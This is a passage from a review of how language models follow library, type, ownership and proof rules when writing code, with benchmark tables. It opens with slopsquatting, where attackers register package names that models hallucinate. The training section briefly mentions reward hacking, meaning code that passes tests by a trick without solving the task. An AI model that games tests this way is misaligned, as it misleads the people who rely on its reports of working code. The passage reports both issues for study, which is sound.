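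An invented package name normally causes an obvious error, because the installation fails. But if an attacker has already registered a malicious package under that name, a practice known as slopsquatting, the installation succeeds and the user gets no warning. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that collecting such names would cost an attacker about $1,160.

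So far, attackers seem to have done this rarely. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and one of those packages carried malware. However, at least 23 names the models suggested belonged to packages that had contained malware until the registries removed it. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, and only one of its names was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect of publication.

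Checking that a package exists before installing it is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong package names that small, locally run models produced already existed on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes of real packages.

### Imports from libraries that keep changing

Generated code can also fail when it uses a real package that has since been reorganised. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) studies LangChain and other fast-changing Python frameworks for building applications on language models. In one example, GPT-5.2 imported a tool for reading PDF files from `langchain.document_loaders`, but LangChain's developers had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`, so the program could not run.

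The researchers first examined 100 files written by models including Mistral and DeepSeek. They found 228 library errors, and 84 of the files had at least one.

| Error | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Right component, wrong location | 40.8 |
| Missing import | 34.6 |
| Invented library or component | 12.3 |
| Outdated import | 7.5 |
| Unused import | 4.8 |

The 84% figure applies only to these tasks. In a second set of 300 tasks, models from the same two companies made 0.7 and 1.0 errors per file, compared with 2.3 in the first set. Unused imports are untidy, but they don't break a library contract.

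Majdoub and colleagues then tried supplying documentation. In their system, one agent lists the libraries a task needs, fetches their official documentation from the web and keeps the relevant import lines and examples. A second agent writes the code, and a third checks it against the documentation and compiler messages and sends it back if something is wrong.

| Model | Correct files, prompt only (%) | Correct files, full system (%) | Library errors, prompt only | Library errors, full system |
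|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 85 | 168 | 104 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 83 | 196 | 114 |
| Qwen3 | 67 | 82 | 212 | 122 |
| Mistral | 64 | 78 | 302 | 137 |
| Llama 3 | 61 | 77 | 339 | 176 |

Retrieving documentation accounted for most of the improvement. With only that step removed, DeepSeek-V3 made 177 errors, not far below the 196 it made without the system. The improvement was largest for references to things that don't exist. GPT-5's invented libraries fell from 28 to 11, while its wrong-location errors fell only from 35 to 31. Excluding harmless unused imports, GPT-5's total errors fell by 33% rather than 38%.

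The study counts a file as "correct" if it compiles, which is a weak standard. Python can compile a file that calls a nonexistent function or runs a binary search on an unsorted list, so the percentages don't show how many programs worked as intended.

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) found that models often invent endpoints (the addresses of a web service's operations) and arguments. Web services allow a stricter remedy because many publish a formal specification that lists both. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) uses this specification for constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next token that would make the call violate the specification, so the model can't invent an endpoint. Enforcing rules that appear only in the specification's written descriptions still needs more research.

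### Calls that belong to another version

Many projects stay on old library versions for years, so the newest form of a call may be wrong for them. *GitChameleon 2.0* deliberately uses versions released between 2014 and 2023, which were in most models' training data. The low first-attempt scores therefore suggest that the models had difficulty telling versions apart, rather than that they had never seen the right one.

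Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined this on a larger scale in *LibEvoBench*, with 29 versions of the scientific Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They criticise an earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, for relying mainly on functions that never changed. Theirs separates stable functions from those that developers added, removed or altered. The models have to fill in a missing call, identify a function from its description, and recall a function's parameters. These are average scores out of 100.

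| Model | Stable functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The gap was widest for the newest versions. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to training data that mixes code from many releases without labeling the version. When the prompt stated the required version, models changed some answers but were right no more often. The models answered without extended reasoning. When three of them were allowed to reason first, their scores on PyTorch rose, but the gap still widened at the same rate from release to release.

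Adding a description of the missing function raised scores by 10 to 20 points, which the paper presents as evidence that documentation helps. This evidence is weak because the description concealed the function's name but told the model which operation the original programmer wanted, and the unfinished code may not have made that clear. Much of the gain could come from knowing the goal better rather than knowing the contract.

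The scoring also counts some harmless choices as errors, because for function names it accepts only the original programmer's choice. Many of the models' errors were real functions of the requested version, some of which may have been reasonable alternatives. Many others were functions that no version contained, and few were functions that existed only in another version. Cipollone and colleagues consider the models' habit of falling back on familiar functions dangerous, because a familiar function that still runs gives no sign of a problem, and an agent looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. Parameters give clearer evidence that models confuse versions. When models had to recall a function's full list of parameters, generally 6 to 14% of their answers belonged to another version.

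SvelteBench tests whether models can write components for version 5 of Svelte, a framework for building web pages, by running predefined tests on their code (Svelte Themes, *Svelte Bench*). Its creator, Khromov, wrote in *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY* (2025) that most models struggled because the new syntax was rare in their training data, though the title suggests that at least one had mastered it. Success with one new version doesn't show that a model can handle others.

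A perfect score on SvelteBench would show that a model can write components of the kind tested in the current version of the Svelte framework, but not that it can switch between versions. A model that always wrote Svelte 5 could get full marks and still write the wrong code for a project that uses Svelte 4. The prompt also affects what the benchmark measures. In one May 2025 run, the prompt contained abridged documentation, including the change from `let count = 0` to `let count = $state(0)`, so that run measured how well models follow a contract they are given.

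### Preconditions that appear only in documentation

Data-science libraries have many rules like `bisect_left`'s requirement that its list be sorted, and whether a program breaks one can depend on the data. For example, `SimpleImputer`, in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, fills gaps in a table. A program might use it to replace each missing value with its column's average, then print the second column. If that column has no values, there is no average, so `SimpleImputer` drops the column, which the documentation mentions in a single sentence. The print statement then fails with an IndexError. The program would work if the column had even one number.

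*Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi, 2025) tested whether models can find such faults. It used 38 real misuses of five libraries, including this one, and a corrected version of each. Models had to decide whether each piece of code was correct, then explain and repair any fault. A detection counted only if the explanation was accurate.

Some prompts contained only the code and the library's name. Others added the relevant rule from the documentation, where one existed, or both the rule and a sample of the data. In a more realistic version, the model had to request documentation pages and data itself. The table shows the detection score (F1) and the percentage of misuses repaired.

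| Information | Llama 3.1 405B, detection | Llama, repaired | GPT-4o, detection | GPT-4o, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 52.4 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Code and rule | 56.5 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 |
| Code, rule and data | 61.2 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 43.6 |
| Whatever the model requests | 43.3 | 21.1 | 48.7 | 39.5 |

The gains from adding the rule and data are modest partly because only 18 of the 38 misuses had an explicit rule in the documentation. On those 18, Llama's detection score rose from 54 to 68 with both the rule and data. But the extra information lowered GPT-4o mini's detection score from 49 to 39, and the model sometimes reported faults that weren't there.

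The last row matters most in practice, because a model isn't normally given the one sentence it needs. GPT-4o requested documentation 111 times, but only 26 of those requests were for the function that might be misused. It then received the whole page and had to find the rule in it. Documentation repaired some of these faults when someone had already worked out where to look, but working that out is a large part of the problem. These models are from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher, but a model still has no reason to look up a function it hasn't identified as a possible source of error.

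### Call order and the results of earlier calls

Programs often use the result of one call as the input to the next, so a model has to keep track of what each call has changed. Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) built 120 tasks of this kind in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*. Each run of a correct program makes five calls to one of three targets, which are a web service that stores user sessions, PyTorch and a speech-generation service. The researchers generated valid sequences of calls using a model of what each call requires and changes, then had GPT-4.1 turn them into instructions. The models under test received the documentation.

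GPT-4.1 did best of the five models, solving 56% of tasks, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 25%. Familiarity with a library seems to matter even when its documentation is in the prompt. GPT-4.1 solved 78% of the PyTorch tasks but less than half that share of the session-service tasks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the many public PyTorch examples, though they note that the session service also involves more complicated data handling. Private libraries, which have no public examples, should be harder still, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the cases where models are most likely to hallucinate.

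How often failing programs crashed depended on the library. PyTorch rejects a calculation if the dimensions of its inputs don't match, so many failures were crashes. The speech service accepts almost any input of the right general kind, and 52 to 83% of failures with it, depending on the model, were programs that ran to the end but did the wrong thing, such as making a phone call in the wrong voice.

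Some contracts also require a program to set something up before a call and release it afterwards. This is particularly difficult in fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed a library random inputs to find bugs. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports that wrong call order, missing set-up and incorrect clean-up were the most common failures in both human-written and model-written harnesses. These mistakes can crash a library that has no bug.

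The paper addresses this by having one agent research the rules before another writes any code. For each function, the first agent reads the official declaration and its stated preconditions, then finds two or three places where working software calls the function and studies the surrounding code, along with tests and examples. It must cite a file and line number for every rule it reports. The existing callers are useful because they show the calls in an order that works, which a list of functions and their parameters does not.

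## Language rules and program invariants

A program must meet certain conditions even if it calls no library. Some come from the programming language and apply to every program written in it. The table shows one violation for each of four kinds of language rule.

| Rule | Breach | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Types: each operation needs the right kind of value | Adding 4 to a list | A TypeScript compiler reports an error; Python stops at that line |
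| Scope: a name works only in a certain part of the program | Using `i` outside the function that defines it | A TypeScript compiler reports an error; Python stops at that line |
| Ownership (Rust): nothing else may change a value while a reference to it is still in use | Deleting the start of a message, then reading a view of the deleted part | The Rust compiler reports an error |
| Defined behaviour (C): the programmer must avoid certain operations | Reading the fourth item of a three-item list | Anything at all |

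The last row is the most dangerous. A C version of `cheapest_at_least` with a floor of 10 would read the memory just past the end of the list. Under the C standard, this is undefined behaviour, which means any result is allowed. The program may crash or return whatever number happens to be there. Compilers may also assume that such a read never occurs, so the result can change when a programmer turns on optimisation.

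Other conditions depend on what a particular program is for. A price list has to stay sorted, and an account balance must never go negative. An ordinary compiler accepts a program that breaks these invariants, because an unsorted list and a balance of −20 are both valid values. Someone has to work out what the invariants are, then check every line that could break them.

### Spotting a broken language rule

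A model that knows a language's rules should be able to tell whether a program breaks one. Marinov and colleagues test this with a task called PrEx (program executability prediction), which uses the C-like language and formal rules of PLSemanticsBench. The prompt contains the grammar, all the rules and one program. The model must either answer that the program runs, or answer that it fails and give the number of the rule that describes the error.

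The dataset contains 491 valid programs and five broken copies of each. One copy divides by zero, one takes the remainder of a division by zero, and one uses an undeclared variable. The other two have a `break` or a `continue` outside any loop. Each copy differs from its original by only a line or two, so length and style don't reveal which programs are broken. A model that always answered "it runs" would score 17%.

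The nine models were open-weight, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are three of the strongest models' scores with the small-step rules, in percent. Qwen2.5-Coder appears twice because it was tested with and without writing out its steps.

| Model | Programs | Usual meanings | Operators swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | Human-written | 98 | 71 | 88 |
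| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | Machine-generated | 90 | 57 | 57 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with steps | Human-written | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with steps | Machine-generated | 76 | 51 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with steps | Human-written | 97 | 78 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with steps | Machine-generated | 77 | 44 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct answer | Human-written | 92 | 71 | 45 |
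| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct answer | Machine-generated | 69 | 36 | 34 |

These models rarely miss a broken rule in short programs where the language's constructs have their usual meanings. Marinov and colleagues conclude from the other columns that models rely on learned associations, and Thimmaiah and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

The scores of 71 to 78% for swapped operators probably overstate how well the models follow the new rules. The swap leaves remainders, `break`, `continue` and declarations alone, so of the five errors only division by zero changes its appearance. With * now meaning division, it is written as `3045 * 0`, which is a harmless multiplication under the usual rules. A model that ignored the new rules would miss that one program in six and could still score 83%. The three strongest models scored a little below that on the human-written programs, and Marinov and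 colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap.

This may also explain why new symbols hurt performance more than swapped operators here, the reverse of what PLSemanticsBench found. New symbols replace every operator and keyword, so they affect all five errors.

The scoring is strict about rule numbers. On one five-line program, the DeepSeek model recognised a remainder by zero but got no credit because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Most errors were more serious. On the programs that a language model had translated from contest solutions, the DeepSeek model made 822 errors, and in 695 of them it declared a broken program valid.

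### Type errors, and blocking them during generation

Writing code that obeys a language's rules is a different task from judging finished code, and type rules cause most of the errors. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had six open-weight models write TypeScript and found that 94% of the compile errors were failed type checks and 6% were syntax errors.

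Their remedy is a form of constrained decoding, which changes how software picks each token and can keep a model from generating nonexistent web endpoints.

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one.
2. A checker determines whether the code so far, with this token added, could still grow into a well-typed program.
3. If it could, the software keeps the token. If not, it sets that token's probability to zero and draws again.
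4. The model may stop only when the code is a complete, well-typed program.

An ordinary compiler can't do the second step, because it rejects every unfinished program. So Mündler and colleagues wrote a checker that reads the code from left to right, records the type of each variable, and searches for ways to finish the current expression. In this example, the model has reached the middle of a call.

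```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` needs a string, but `num` is a number. Without constraints, Meta's CodeLlama 34B continued after `num` with `, 10)`, which is correct syntax but a type error. The checker starts from the type `number` and tries the operations that TypeScript allows on it. One of these is `.toString`, a function that returns a string when called. The checker therefore blocks `, 10)` and allows `.toString()`, which CodeLlama generated under the constraints.

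When the models wrote functions from a description or translated them from Python, the method removed 75% of compile errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have removed 9% and 5%. The number of correct programs rose much less, by 3.5% when models wrote from a description and 5% when they translated, because most programs compiled without the method and a program that compiles can still be wrong. When the task was to repair code that did not compile, the number of correct programs rose by 37%.

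Individual tokens rarely violate the rules. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4% of the time, but a single bad token is enough to stop a program from compiling. The checks made generation 39 to 52% slower.

The method needs the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models generally do not provide in full, and its checker covers only part of TypeScript. It also can't ensure that the model finishes the code. When the checker blocked CodeLlama from using a nonexistent `.sort`, the model switched to `.toString` and then kept chaining calls without completing the function. Because the checker enforces the type rules, well-typed code is little evidence of how well the model knows them.

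### Ownership errors in Rust

Rust's ownership rules are harder to follow because whether a line is legal can depend on the code after it. Code may borrow a value through any number of read-only references, or through one reference that can change it, but not both at once. This example, adapted from one in Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), *Generative Compilation*, breaks that rule.

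```rust
let label = &note[..6];
note.drain(..6);
let urgent = label.contains("HIGH");
```

Here `label` is a view of the first six characters of `note`, not a copy. The second line deletes those characters, and the third tries to read them. In C, the equivalent code could read memory that now holds something else. The Rust compiler rejects the Rust version, and one fix is to make `label` a copy by adding `.to_string()` to the first line. The first two lines would compile if the third did not use `label`.

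Constrained decoding handles such errors badly. The program can still be completed correctly until the model writes the dot after `label` in the third line. A checker that blocked the dot would leave the model to invent another name beginning with "label", because the mistake is two lines earlier and the model can't go back to fix it. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues say that nobody has built such a checker for Rust and that the relevant part of the Rust compiler has more than 600,000 lines.

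They let the model go back instead. While it writes, their software repeatedly fills the gaps in the unfinished file with placeholders that fit any type and gives the result to the real compiler. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the model receives the message and starts again. The table shows how often, in percent, code still failed to compile when models translated 20 complex C projects into Rust.

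| Model | No compiler feedback | Feedback on finished code | Feedback during writing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 46.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 85.5 | 36.0 | 35.1 |

Strong models of 2026 got about half of these translations to compile unaided. The researchers chose tasks that produce many compile errors, so errors should be less common in everyday Rust. Ordinary feedback on finished code fixed most of the failures, and earlier feedback added a smaller gain. Translations that compiled often still failed their tests. Claude Opus 4.8 ended with 97% of its translations compiling and 62% passing their tests.

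It is less clear how much of the difficulty is due to ownership. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) attributes most compile errors in such translations to Rust's safety rules, particularly ownership and borrowing. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that ordinary type mismatches were the most frequent error, at more than a third of reports, although their figures also include a task about changed libraries.

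A low error rate can also be misleading, because Rust programs can use raw pointers inside blocks marked `unsafe`, and the compiler does not check raw pointers for ownership. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that models frequently resort to `unsafe` blocks or raw pointers when the compiler rejects their code. The code then compiles, but it loses the protection that was the reason for moving from C to Rust.

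### Proving a loop correct

A model can't work out an invariant from compiler messages alone if the invariant depends on what the program is for. Loop invariants are the classic example, because a proof about a loop has to hold for any number of iterations. This function adds up a list.

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices):
        s = s + prices[i]
        i = i + 1
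    return s
```

To prove that the function returns the sum of all the prices, we need a loop invariant, a condition that is true every time the program reaches the `while` line. A suitable invariant is that s is the sum of the first i prices and i is between 0 and n, the length of the list. The invariant has to meet three requirements.

1. **It is true at the start.** Both s and i are 0, and the sum of no prices is 0.
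2. **Each pass preserves it.** Suppose it is true and the loop runs once more, so i is less than n. The pass adds the next price to s, which makes s the sum of the first i + 1 prices, and then raises i by 1. Since i was less than n, the new i is at most n.
3. **It is strong enough at the end.** The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. The invariant says that i is at most n, so i equals n, and s is the sum of all n prices.

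The proof shows that the answer is right if the loop ends. It does end, because i rises by 1 on each pass and n stays the same.

Finding the invariant is the hard part, since many true statements fail one of the conditions. "i is at least 0" is always true but doesn't constrain s, so it fails the third condition. Leaving out "i is at most n" also breaks the third condition, because the proof then can't rule out the loop stopping with i greater than n.

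GPT-4o made this mistake in an example from Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*. A C loop runs m times, with a counter j that starts at 1. Each pass either adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1 from it. The task is to prove that a ends up between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that a is always between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but gave no upper limit for j.

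When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the first one with "a is between −m and m". This is true on every pass, but it fails the second condition, preservation, which must be provable from the invariant alone. The invariant allows a to equal m when one pass remains, and that pass could raise a to m + 1, outside that range.

Their tool, Loris, gives more specific feedback. It asks the model to write out its proof in words, has a model translate the steps into logical formulas, and checks each one with a solver. In this case the solver rejected the step from "j is greater than m" to "j equals m + 1". Loris told GPT-4o which step was wrong, GPT-4o added the missing limit, and the proof then succeeded.

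### How often models find the invariant

Li and colleagues ran Loris five times on each of 460 single-loop C programs. The table shows the percentage of runs that produced a working invariant.

| Model | At the first attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 93.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.3 | 89.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.4 | 81.9 |

Any sensible way of retrying would produce much of this rise. Two earlier tools that combine GPT-4.1 with symbolic search succeeded in about 85% of runs on the same programs, so checking the model's own reasoning added roughly 8 points over these tools. This kind of feedback could not fix some failures. For example, one program could be proved only by noticing that a branch never runs, and checking single steps did not lead GPT-4.1 to notice that.

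Repair without such help seems to be much harder. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) reports that models generated correct invariants up to 78% of the time but repaired at most 16% of incorrect ones. The programs and models differ from those in the Loris study, so the gap between the two studies can't be attributed to feedback alone.

High scores are not always due to the model alone. *LimICE* (2026) solves 88.8% of a set of problems with linear invariants (those without multiplied variables) using a model with only 7 billion parameters, but a symbolic learner takes over where the model fails. The learner matters more as the model gets weaker.

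Models seem to have more trouble with some other parts of a proof than with invariants. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, removed steps from finished proofs about Rust programs and had ten models restore them. The models could often restore a step when they could see enough of the nearby proof, but their accuracy fell sharply when even a little more was missing, which suggests that they relied heavily on the remaining steps. They had the most trouble with steps that link one part of a proof to the next, and with assertions, which state what is true at one line.

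### Programs that come with a proof

Verified code comes with a proof that it meets a written specification on every permitted input. The specification has preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the result must satisfy. Dafny is a language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, the programmer adds hints such as loop invariants, and a solver does the rest of the proof. Lean is a language for writing complete proofs, which a small program called the kernel checks. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking its type.

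Models have improved quickly on DafnyBench, which gives them Dafny programs with the hints missing. The best score was about 68% in the original study, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), and a single model had reached 89% by September 2025. Results also vary widely by language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 wrote verified programs for 76% of 157 tasks in Dafny and 31% in Verus.

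In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested writing code, specifications and proofs separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. With one attempt per task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. Given the specification and the code, it wrote a proof that Verus accepted for 13.8%. It did all three for 6.8%.

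Five months later, in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model could run Lean any number of times, but it could not edit the code or the theorem.

One problem is to reverse the digits of a number. The program moves the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res` until `cur` is 0. These are the values for 123.

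| | `cur` | `res` |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 123 | 0 |
| After one pass | 12 | 3 |
| After two passes | 1 | 32 |
| After three passes | 0 | 321 |

Opus 5.5 used the invariant that neither number is negative and that continuing from the current pair gives the expected answer. In every row, moving the remaining digits of `cur` onto `res` gives 321. The published Verus proof has nearly the same invariant. The model may have seen that proof, which has been public since May 2026, but there was no Lean proof of these theorems for it to copy.

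The jump from 14% to 100% can't be attributed to any one change, because the model, the tools and the number of attempts all changed at once. To partly separate these effects, Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Opus 5.5 is clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 was, but on hard problems it still needs feedback on its errors. Some models failed even with feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of a sample of ten theorems at any reasoning setting, while the newer Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort or above.

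Larger software remains difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) built 43 Lean projects from real repositories, in which an agent had to write a total of 743 functions and prove 2,705 specifications. The best agent finished 27 projects, and ten were not finished by any agent. The unsolved specifications were mostly about invariants that span several modules. Agents tried to prove each one on its own, whereas a human team would first prove shared lemmas (smaller results that many proofs can use). Changing a function to make one proof easier also broke proofs elsewhere.

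### Very long proofs, and whether they prove the right thing

A proof's size alone does not stop models from completing it. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, completed the work in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

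A proof checker rejects a file if one name is undefined or one step does not follow from the steps before it. It would have rejected the output of the early neural network that opened a proof and closed a lemma within the first page. Models can now satisfy very strict formal rules over very long outputs when a checker rejects every error. This result depends on the checker as well as the model, and it does not show how many of the steps were right the first time.

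A proof checker confirms only that a proof is valid for the theorem as stated. For Fermat's Last Theorem, there is little risk that the statement is wrong, because it fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries. Software specifications are longer, and people get them wrong. One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if it is absent. The first specification accepted the answer [−9, −8] because it did not rule out other negative positions. Xie and colleagues found 60 such incomplete specifications by checking whether they rejected wrong answers. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, which revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

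A specification for `cheapest_at_least` can easily be too weak. An obvious postcondition is that the result is at least `floor`, but with [3, 5, 9] and a floor of 4, a function that returned 9 would pass. Adding that no price in the list is both at least `floor` and lower than the result excludes 9 but still allows 4.50, which is not in the list. A third clause must require the result to come from the list.

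The preconditions can also be wrong. If they require a sorted list with at least one price that reaches the floor, a verifier will accept the original function unchanged. The function still stops with an IndexError when a customer enters a floor of 10, but the proof remains valid because the preconditions exclude that input.

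## What specialised training on code changes

Compilers and proof checkers catch errors after a model has made them. Specialised training should leave fewer errors to catch, but most kinds of training reward something other than following a language's rules.

| Training | What it rewards | How a model can do well without applying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| More code in pretraining | Predicting the next token of existing programs | Continue each line as most programmers would |
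| Fine-tuning on instructions | Reproducing worked answers to programming requests | Adapt the answer to a similar request |
| Reinforcement learning on tests | Code that passes a set of tests | Get only the tested cases right |
| Distilled reasoning | Reproducing a stronger model's written reasoning | Imitate the style of the reasoning |
| Execution traces | Predicting which line runs next and what each variable then holds | Learn how common kinds of short program usually run |
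| Renamed copies of programs | Giving the same answer whatever the names are | Ignore only the kinds of name that appeared in training |

### More code, and tidier code

In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) compared several kinds of training data on one model with 3 billion parameters. The model had already been trained on 12 trillion tokens of mixed text, and they continued its training on one mixture at a time. After 100 billion tokens of ordinary public code, it correctly predicted 33.4% of CRUXEval's outputs. After 600 billion it predicted 34.0%, and its score for writing HumanEval functions had risen only from 28.7% to 31.1%. The longer run went through the same 120 billion tokens five times, so fresh code might have helped more. Still, more training on raw code hardly improved output prediction, perhaps because the text of a program rarely shows what values its variables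 take.

The researchers had a language model rewrite 45.7 million files to follow official style guides and include tests and documentation. Training on the rewritten files alone raised the HumanEval score to 40.9%, but the MBPP score was 5.6%, compared with 58.7% after training on ordinary code. Some MBPP tests call functions by names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, where the official Python style is `is_power_of_two`. The model named its functions in the official style, so these tests could not find them. Training on an even mix of original and rewritten files gave an MBPP score of 60.3%.

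Gupta and colleagues attribute the collapse to mismatched naming conventions rather than a loss of ability, which is fair for the algorithms. But in a real project, a misnamed function breaks every file that calls it. The training had made a good habit into a tendency strong enough to override the name that the tests required.

### Fine-tuning on instructions

The same researchers then fine-tuned two versions of the model on 5 million Python tasks with solutions. One version had been trained on 600 billion tokens of ordinary code, and the other on the same number of tokens from a mixture of rewritten files, programming questions, developer conversations and execution traces. The table gives their scores in percent.

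| Model | Writing HumanEval functions | Predicting CRUXEval outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| Ordinary code, then fine-tuning | 76.8 | 29.3 |
| Mixture | 46.3 | 44.3 |
| Mixture, then fine-tuning | 83.5 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved function writing, but output prediction scores fell by about five points in both versions. So a small model can get much better at writing correct code without getting better at predicting what code returns. The drop may be partly due to the question format, which the fine-tuning data did not use.

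Fine-tuning can improve output prediction when the training data include that task. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three general and coding models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on data that included 32,400 examples of reasoning about code. Their CRUXEval output scores rose from 36–42% to about 55%. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder contest problems, the same training lowered scores, and DeepSeek-Coder's fell from 40.8% to 12.6%. In both studies, fine-tuning helped most on tasks like those in the training data and sometimes worsened performance on others.

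### Rewards for passing tests

Meta used reinforcement learning with test-based rewards in the last stage of training Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters described in *CWM* (2025). A solution to a programming contest problem received a reward of 1 if it passed every test within the time and memory limits, and −1 otherwise.

Such a reward misses the same errors as the tests behind it. The faulty `cheapest_at_least` would get the full reward if the tests used only sorted lists with modest floors, and the model isn't penalised for breaking contracts and invariants unless a test exposes them. Passing the tests with a trick that doesn't solve the task, known as reward hacking, also earns as much reward as solving it.

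The reward can also be too sparse. If a model never solves a task, every attempt gets the same −1, so training cannot favour the attempts that came closest. For repair tasks that CWM had never solved, Meta put the hidden test into the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate from zero to about 30%, and removed the hints later in training. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) replaced test results with a reward for passing static checks. This improved three of their four models and cut training time by up to half for some. They measured the improvement on short exercises and contest problems, so it does not show whether the models learned rules that matter in larger programs.

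Rewards for passing tests can still improve a model's ability to predict what code does when it runs. When reasoning in ordinary language, CWM correctly predicted 83.3% of CRUXEval's outputs before reinforcement learning and 94.3% afterwards. The reinforcement learning tasks were contests, software repairs and mathematics, and none asked for a program's output. The two tests used different sampling settings, which may account for a little of the gain. Checking its own code without running it helps a model solve contest problems, and some of that skill plausibly carried over to predicting outputs.

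### Distilled reasoning, and a comparison of coding and general models

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, greatly improves output prediction. In the study by Spiess and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got 36% of the original CRUXEval outputs right, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 65%. The same distillation raised Qwen2.5 Math 7B from 35% to 65%.

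In one comparison, a distilled model reasoned less reliably than the model it was trained to imitate. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, collected reasoning from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it, on four coding tasks including output prediction. Three other language models judged whether each chain of reasoning was consistent and led coherently to a solution, and people settled the doubtful cases. Together they rejected 15% of the chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 40% of those from the distilled model. The distilled model is also far smaller, so distillation may not explain the whole difference.

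Spiess and colleagues' results also let us compare distilled reasoning about code with distilled reasoning in general. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron models on worked reasoning from programming contests, while the DeepSeek-R1 distillations were trained on a broader mixture. The table also includes Qwen2.5 Instruct, the general model on which NVIDIA based both Nemotron models. The first three score columns cover all 800 CRUXEval functions, and the last covers the 684 that had ten new inputs. All figures are percentages.

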